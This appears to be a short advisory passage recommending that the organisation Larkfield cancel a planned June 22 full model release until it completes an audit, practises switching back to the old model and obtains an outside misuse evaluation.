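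Larkfield doesn't meet the conditions for a full release, because it hasn't finished the audit or tested switching back to the old model. It should cancel the full release planned for June 22 now, since pressure to keep the date will grow as it approaches. Over the next three weeks, it can practice the switch, finish the audit and ask an outside evaluator to test the final version for misuse. A limited release on June 22, with the riskiest cyber tools turned off, is reasonable only if the practice and audit go well and the evaluator has found nothing serious by then.

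Proceeding on schedule would be defensible if the old head had approved the final version before leaving, with written reasons and no open objections, and if the deputy had worked on the evaluations and agreed. Larkfield would also need to have practiced the switch back. Even then, the deputy should review the evidence again and be free to say no on June 21.
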